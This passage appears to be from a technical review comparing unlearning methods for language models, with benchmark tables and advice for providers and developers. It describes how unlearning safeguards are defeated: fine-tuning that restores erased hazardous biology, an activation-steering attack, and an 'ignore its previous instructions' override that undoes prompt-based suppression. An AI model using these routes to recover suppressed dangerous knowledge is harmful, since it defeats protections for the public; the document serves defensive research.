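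*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) introduces another method, MASC. Rounding the weights of a model unlearned with MASC to 4 bits raised its score for answering questions about MUSE's news articles by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the 33.1 that Turani and colleagues measured for a retrained model. On the Harry Potter novels, rounding lowered the corresponding score by 5.4 points to 25.5. Weight changes large enough to survive rounding may still be easy to reverse by fine-tuning, so a model that passes the rounding test also needs the relearning test.

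## How activation-based erasure compares with other unlearning methods

Many unlearning methods change the prompt, lower the probability of unwanted text, edit selected weights, or keep the knowledge out of the model during training, instead of acting on activations directly. No single experiment compares all of them, but several experiments include representation misdirection (RMU), so it can serve as a common reference point.

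### Prompts and filters

The easiest way to suppress a subject is to tell the model in its prompt not to discuss it, or to block answers that mention it. Turani and colleagues tested three methods that change the model's input. In-context unlearning puts generic rewrites of the forgotten examples into the prompt, RAG-based unlearning edits a database from which the model's input is supplemented, and ECO corrupts the input vectors of prompts that a classifier flags. On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, the models' forgetting scores before unlearning were between 0.01 and 0.09. In-context and RAG-based unlearning never scored above 0.09, and ECO scored at most 0.26. GUARD-IT, which rotates activations when a question resembles the forget set, scored between 0.53 and 0.68.

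That score depends on how much probability the model still assigns to the true answers, so methods that only withhold those answers score poorly. Turani and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which prompts and output filters did about as well as fine-tuning when judged only on the text of the answers.

A prompt is easy to override, though. *DUET* (2026) tested this with 500 questions about Harry Potter. The original model scored 40.0 for giving the answers meant to be forgotten, and an optimised prompt lowered this to 4.5. When the user told the prompted model to ignore its previous instructions, the score rose to 37.6. *DUET* trains a model to imitate the prompted one, so it needs no prompt afterwards. The same instruction raised this model's score only from 6.0 to 7.3, but withstanding one such instruction is a much weaker requirement than withstanding fine-tuning.

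### Making the unwanted text less probable

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. For a forget-set question $x$ with the answer $y$, it minimises

$$\ln p(y \mid x)$$

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee point out in *BLADE* (2026) that the text's log-probability has no lower limit, so training never reaches a point at which the text counts as forgotten. The gradient even grows as forgetting proceeds. For a single token with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to the model's score for that token is $1 - p$, which rises from 0.01 when the model is 99% sure of the token to 0.99 when the probability has dropped to 1%. The updates keep changing weights that also support other knowledge, which disappears along with the target.

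Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. It compares the current probability of the answer with the probability $p_0$ that the original model assigned to it:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_F\, \ln\!\left(1 + \rho^{\beta}\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

Differentiating gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$\frac{2\rho^{\beta}}{1 + \rho^{\beta}}$$

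This factor is 1 at the start, when $\rho = 1$, and approaches zero as the answer becomes less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a 40-token answer, when each token is a third as probable as before, $\rho$ is about $10^{-19}$ and the factor is about 0.02. With a very small $\beta$, the factor hardly changes and NPO turns into gradient ascent.

On TOFU's ten-author set, gradient ascent reduced the utility of a one-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.60 to 0.00, and NPO reduced it to 0.45. NPO delays the collapse but does not rule it out, because the factor that scales down its gradient never reaches zero. When Turani and colleagues split the forget set into ten successive requests, a three-billion-parameter model trained with NPO produced gibberish by the sixth.

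NPO is also easy to reverse. Shankar and colleagues report that it leaves the model at a sharp minimum of its loss, where small changes to the weights undo the unlearning. Sharpness-aware training counters this by minimising the loss under the worst small change to the weights. This reportedly made NPO as robust as TAR, though an attacker can still defeat TAR by training small added matrices.

BLADE, the method that Toufikuzzaman and colleagues propose, gives forgetting a definite end point. It makes the model uncertain instead of making one answer improbable. If $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for a token and $V$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, the loss is

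$$\max(0,\; 0.7 \ln V - H)$$

averaged over the forget set. Once the entropy reaches 70% of its maximum, the gradient for that token is exactly zero. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, this is as uncertain as an even choice among about 3,800 of them. Before each forgetting step, BLADE trains briefly on the retain set to repair earlier damage. A penalty on retain-set errors rises whenever they exceed a limit and comes down ten times more slowly. All changes go into low-rank adapters, so a developer can switch them off to get the original model back.

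BLADE suppresses the true answers more than the usual standard for unlearning requires, which is to match a model retrained without the forget set. On the ten-author set with a one-billion-parameter Llama, it lowered their average probability to 1.5%, compared with 12.7% for the retrained model. The unlearned model sometimes answers questions about the forgotten authors with meaningless tokens. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues regard this as more honest than an invented answer, but it also reveals that something was deleted. After one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set, BLADE's combined score fell by 69% on average. Some of that drop may reflect new learning rather than recovered knowledge, since the fine-tuning data contained the answers and the test had no control model.

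### Using the model as its own classifier

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, start from the observation that a model can already tell an expert's text from a novice's. A passage is more probable after a prompt that announces an expert if it sounds like one. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), uses this difference to build a target for every next token $x$:

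$$p_{\text{target}}(x) \;\propto\; p(x)\left(\frac{p(x \mid \text{novice})}{p(x \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose a model gives a technical term a probability of 0.6 and a vague phrase 0.4. After the expert prompt the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and after the novice prompt 0.2 and 0.8. With $\eta = 1$, the two products are 0.15 and 1.6, so the target probability of the technical term is $0.15/1.75$, or about 0.09.

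ELM trains low-rank adapters to match these targets on text about the concept and to keep the original predictions on other text. A third loss, which RMU lacks, protects fluency by training the new model on passages that the original model writes with the altered probabilities. The new model thus learns what to write in place of the erased material. On WMDP, ELM brought accuracy close to random guessing, and its models wrote more fluently than RMU's when asked about the erased subjects.

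ELM and RMU both give activations on forget-set text unusually large norms in early layers. After ELM the norms return to normal in the middle layers, but after RMU they stay abnormal throughout. Linear probes detected no trace of the hazardous knowledge in either model, but fine-tuning brings back much of what both methods suppress.

### Editing concept features in the weights

The comparison that best shows this comes from Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. Their method, PISCES, uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the same tool as the clamping experiments, but applies it to the weights. An SAE trained on MLP outputs can also break down the fixed vectors $v_i$ that make up those outputs:

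$$v_i \approx \sum_f m_{i,f}\, w_f$$

Here $w_f$ is the direction of feature $f$ and $m_{i,f}$ is its strength in $v_i$. The team looks for features whose direction raises or lowers the probability of tokens belonging to the concept, and checks the candidates by hand. Let $\hat m_f$ be the greatest strength of feature $f$ in any vector of the layer. PISCES edits a vector only if

$$m_{i,f} \ge \tau\, \hat m_f$$

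and then sets the strength to $-\mu \hat m_f$ and rebuilds the vector. With $\hat m_f = 4$, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\mu = 1$, a strength of 3 becomes −4, while a vector with a strength of 1 stays as it was. Editing every vector would do more harm, because the SAE rebuilds each one slightly wrongly and the errors add up. Clamping needs a gate to decide when to act. An edited vector needs none, since it affects the output only when the text activates it.

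Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, guns and uranium, and tried 100 settings for each combination of method, model and concept. They then fine-tuned the models on text about the erased concept, with the answers to the test questions removed. Every number below is a percentage of the original model's score.

| Model | Method | Questions on the concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Concept after retraining |
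|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

On Llama, the differences between PISCES and RMU before retraining are far smaller than the margins of error. PISCES did better after retraining, which restored nearly everything RMU had suppressed but left PISCES at about two thirds of the original accuracy. Without a model that never knew the concepts, it is impossible to tell how much of that accuracy comes from recovered knowledge. A low score after retraining can also come from damage to the model. MEMIT, which rewrites individual facts, scored 52.1% on Gemma, almost the same as PISCES, but had cut MMLU to 56.9%.

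PISCES depends on the SAE having features that represent the concept. Its results were best for concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and worse for uranium. Erasing one concept from Llama took about a tenth of the computation that RMU used, and each further concept added almost none. These figures exclude training the SAE, which takes a lot of computation and is necessary if nobody has published one for the model.

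### Results on TOFU

Turani and colleagues compared GUARD-IT with 16 other methods under one protocol. Twelve of those methods train the weights, and four act at run time. The table shows selected results for the ten-author set and the largest Llama, with eight billion parameters. The combined score is the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, and fluency is the estimated probability that answers about the forgotten authors are not gibberish.

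| Method | Combined score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Retrained reference | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Gradient difference | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| SimNPO | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| UNDIAL | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| GUARD-IT | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| RMU | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.04 |

UNDIAL, which trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the correct tokens, clearly beat GUARD-IT here. It matched the retrained reference and wrote slightly more fluently than GUARD-IT. SimNPO, a version of NPO without the comparison to the original model, also had a higher combined score than GUARD-IT, but many of its answers were close to gibberish. Gradient difference scored above the reference only because its output was nonsense and so contained no true answers.

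UNDIAL also led on the ten-author set with the three-billion-parameter Llama, by 0.64 to 0.61, and on the larger of two Qwen models. But with the same Llama and only two authors to forget, its forgetting score was 0.08, meaning the model had forgotten almost nothing. GUARD-IT's forgetting score was at least 0.53 in all six combinations of Llama model and forget set, with utility within 0.01 of the original. GUARD-IT's advantage is that it works predictably across models and forget sets, even where another method scores higher.

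These results do not suggest that acting on activations is better in itself. RMU also acts on activations, but it barely made the largest model forget the authors. In that model, CAST, another form of conditional steering, had a forgetting score of 0.49 with ten authors but only 0.08 with two. RMU did better when requests came one after another. After ten requests, the three-billion-parameter model trained with a version of RMU had a combined score of 0.46, while none of the seven other trained methods exceeded 0.10. GUARD-IT scored 0.61.

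### Results on hazardous knowledge

Training a model to add a concept vector to its activations, as Dang and colleagues did, removes more general ability than GUARD-IT's TOFU results might suggest. With the truthfulness vector, MMLU accuracy fell by 3.5 points in Zephyr-7B and 6.6 in Mistral-7B, from 59.6% to 53.0%. Most of this loss comes from the size of the shift rather than the concept, since a random vector lowered Mistral's accuracy by 6.0 points. Subtracting a concept can do more damage. When Dang and colleagues ablated the direction from positive to negative sentiment, Mistral's MMLU accuracy dropped to 45.5%, while its WMDP accuracy was still 30.8%.

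In the noise-training experiments described earlier, at similar levels of forgetting, training Zephyr-7B to add a random vector lowered MMLU accuracy slightly less than NPO did and clearly less than DPO, which trained the model to prefer "I don't know". The truthfulness vector scored 54.9% in separate runs, so it would probably rank between NPO (55.8%) and DPO (53.5%). Gradient ascent is the weakest alternative in this setting, since it also ruined Llama's performance on other subjects in tests by Ataee and Triantafillou.

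Steering can also undo unlearning. Shankar and colleagues describe an attack that, without changing any weights, removed certain directions from the residual stream of a model unlearned on WMDP. The attack restored accuracy on the biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

### Keeping the knowledge out during training

A developer who controls the training run can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed biology that could help someone build a weapon from the data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. Their filter searches each document for key words from a list. If a document contains at least two, a small classifier decides whether to remove it. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier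 and removed every document with at least two listed key words, about 8% of the total. Neither version visibly reduced the models' knowledge outside biology.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breakers, which train a model to turn its activations on harmful text away from their original direction. Circuit breakers did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. Guessing strategies may explain part of this difference. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, so a model without the knowledge can beat chance if it still reads the questions normally. A score near chance (25%) after RMU or circuit breaking may mean that the model can no longer use such clues either.

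The methods differ much more in how well they resist fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times as much as the trained defences did. Training on Wikipedia articles quickly disabled the circuit breakers but had no effect on the filtered models. However, a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts into the prompt. Circuit breakers prevented this, so the two defences complement each other. No combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied documents.

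*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) refines data filtering by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. This gave a better trade-off between removing the target capability and keeping the others, and it worked better in larger models. The largest model tested had about seven billion parameters, and the paper warns that much more capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from a few in the prompt.

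Filtering the training data can't help a model that has already been trained. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found a substitute, which is to train a new model from random weights to imitate the outputs of a model that has unlearned. They first trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were practically identical. When they fine-tuned the bilingual model on Korean, it relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A model that started from random weights and imitated the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Matching a retrained model's outputs therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed, which is a serious weakness of tests such as TOFU's forget quality.

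A developer first unlearns the material with any method, then distils the result by training a fresh model to imitate it on ordinary, unlabelled text. The new model copies only the old one's behaviour, so it has no access to knowledge that the old one no longer expresses. RMU can be used for the first step, but the result depends on how well it has worked. In an arithmetic test, RMU kept only 62% accuracy on the skills to be retained, compared with 80% for a method that maximises entropy, and the model distilled from it was less robust.

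Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by imitation. Their method, UNDO, replaces the weights $\theta$ with

$$(1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model disappears and $\beta$ scales the noise. A larger $\alpha$ makes relearning slower and the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80% of the computation. Those results come from small models and artificial tasks, although UNDO also made unlearning more durable on WMDP. DUET uses imitation too, but if its student starts from the original weights, the bilingual experiment suggests that it may keep the knowledge.

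A developer can also let the model learn the unwanted material but confine it to weights that are easy to delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced this approach, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) improved it with a method called SGTM. SGTM reserves a few attention heads and MLP units in every layer, for instance 1 head of 32 and 64 units of 2,048. Training on text labelled as unwanted updates only the reserved weights. For some of the text labelled as harmless, training treats the reserved weights as zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

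SGTM reserves weights for the unwanted subject, which makes labelling errors less harmful. When a filter misses an unwanted text, the whole model learns from it. With SGTM, most of that learning happens in the reserved weights, because they already handle the subject. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general ability, SGTM removed more biology than filtering did, but needed about 6% more computation to reach that level. Restoring the model's ordinary performance on biology took 13 million tokens of biology text after RMU, 85 million after light filtering, and 92 million after strict filtering or SGTM.

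Newer work extends the idea to other settings. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies it to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs. The method moves hazardous knowledge from the original experts into new, removable ones. Attention and the shared experts stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge they contain presumably remains. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) confines unwanted behaviour to a removable adapter during reinforcement learning, in models of up to eight billion parameters. When a detector flags an example, training updates only that adapter and doubles its gradient to keep the overall strength of training the same.

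### The methods side by side

The table combines these results. TOFU figures are forgetting and utility scores for Llama-3.1-8B on the ten-author set, where the retrained reference scored 0.64 on both. Percentages are shares of the original accuracy in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments with the same model. Token counts come from Shilov and colleagues. Times in minutes are for one graphics processor, and all except GUARD-IT's are for twenty authors and a one-billion-parameter model. "N.c." marks cells without a comparable measurement.

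| Method | What changes | Cost | Forgetting | Retained ability | Resistance to relearning | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated refusal prompt | Input | A longer prompt | TOFU 0.14 | TOFU 0.64 | None, weights unchanged | Remove the prompt |
| GUARD-IT | Activations at run time | 1 to 11 min | TOFU 0.53 | TOFU 0.64 | None, weights unchanged | Delete the vectors |
| Gradient ascent | Weights | 1 min | TOFU 0.99 | TOFU 0.00 | N.c. | Restore a saved copy |
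| NPO | Weights | 6 min | TOFU 0.54 | TOFU 0.61 | N.c. | Restore a saved copy |
| RMU | Weights in a few layers | 2 min | TOFU 0.15; 8% left | TOFU 0.61; 87% on similar subjects | Low: 93% back; 13M tokens | Restore a saved copy |
| Adding a concept vector | Weights in a few layers | 500 training steps | N.c. | N.c. | N.c. | Restore a saved copy |
| ELM | Adapters | About the same as RMU | 21% left | 71% on similar subjects | Low: 103% back | Remove the adapters |
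| PISCES | Selected MLP vectors | A tenth of RMU, plus an SAE | 8% left | 88% on similar subjects | Moderate: 65% back | Restore a saved copy |
| BLADE | Adapters | 13 min | N.c. | N.c. | N.c. | Remove the adapters |
| Data filtering | Training data | Under 1% extra, plus a new training run | N.c. | N.c. | High: 85M to 92M tokens | Teach the material |
| Unlearning, then distillation | All weights | 60 to 80% of retraining | N.c. | N.c. | High in small models | Return to the original model |
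| SGTM | Reserved weights | 6% extra, plus a new training run | N.c. | N.c. | High: 92M tokens | Restore the reserved weights |

RMU's row in the table shows why a single benchmark can mislead. RMU removed little of the model's knowledge about TOFU's fictitious authors, but it suppressed most of the concepts tested by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who tuned its settings for each concept.

### A provider with private weights and frequent requests

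Suppose a company runs a chatbot and receives requests every week to stop it from discussing particular people. Outsiders can't fine-tune the model, so resistance to relearning matters less than speed, stability and the ability to correct a mistake. Gated steering suits this case well because an update takes minutes, a withdrawn request only requires a new set of vectors, and repeated requests don't degrade the model. UNDIAL may unlearn more effectively in a large model, but its combined score in the smallest Llama model was only 0.31 after ten successive requests.

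The company should return a fixed refusal whenever the gate triggers, since GUARD-IT otherwise produces false claims about real people. It should also check outputs for the relevant names, because the gate misses some questions. If the company would rather change the weights, adapters are easier to manage than direct edits. BLADE stayed stable through four successive requests on MUSE's news articles, while the best competing method collapsed after two.

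None of these methods deletes personal data from the model, and GUARD-IT needs the company to keep the data or something derived from it. If the law requires removal, the company can use steering as a stopgap and leave the documents out of its next training run.

### A developer releasing weights

Once the weights are public, anyone can leave out a prompt, a gate or a separate adapter. A developer who uses ELM or BLADE therefore has to merge the adapters into the weights before release. Even then, fine-tuning on a little text about the subject will probably restore much of the knowledge, as it does with RMU. PISCES and the RMU variants that avoid dominant directions resist this better with little downside, but the tests of both were short. These methods may be adequate for erasing a novel or a fictional universe, where the aim is to stop ordinary users from getting the text.

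Unlearning followed by distillation is the best-supported way to remove hazardous knowledge from an existing model. Many developers already distil a large model into a smaller one before release, so unlearning the large model first adds little work for them. The developer should then fine-tune the small model on hazardous text and compare how quickly it learns the material with how quickly a model that never learned it does. If the knowledge returns quickly, the remaining options are to retrain on filtered data or keep the weights private. Unlearning a new version gives very little protection if an earlier version with the knowledge is already public.

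### A developer about to train a new model

If the model has not been trained yet, filtering its training data is the natural starting point. Filtering costs little, its effects survive far more fine-tuning than those of RMU or circuit breakers, and the developer doesn't have to find a direction for the concept. The main difficulty is deciding what to remove. Shilov and colleagues note that when the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* was set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, its precision was 44%, so more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

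SGTM makes sense when labels are unreliable, or when some customers, such as vaccine researchers, need the knowledge. The developer can keep the reserved weights in their version and delete them from the public one. With a filtered model, the developer could give trusted users access to a database of the missing material, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. The evidence for SGTM is weaker than the evidence for filtering, since SGTM's largest test used a model about 27 times smaller than the filtered ones.

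Activation-based training is still useful after either method, because a model that never learned a subject can use information about it supplied in a prompt. Circuit breakers reduce that risk as long as nobody fine-tunes the model. A developer can therefore rely on this combination if it keeps the model's weights private, but not if it publishes them.
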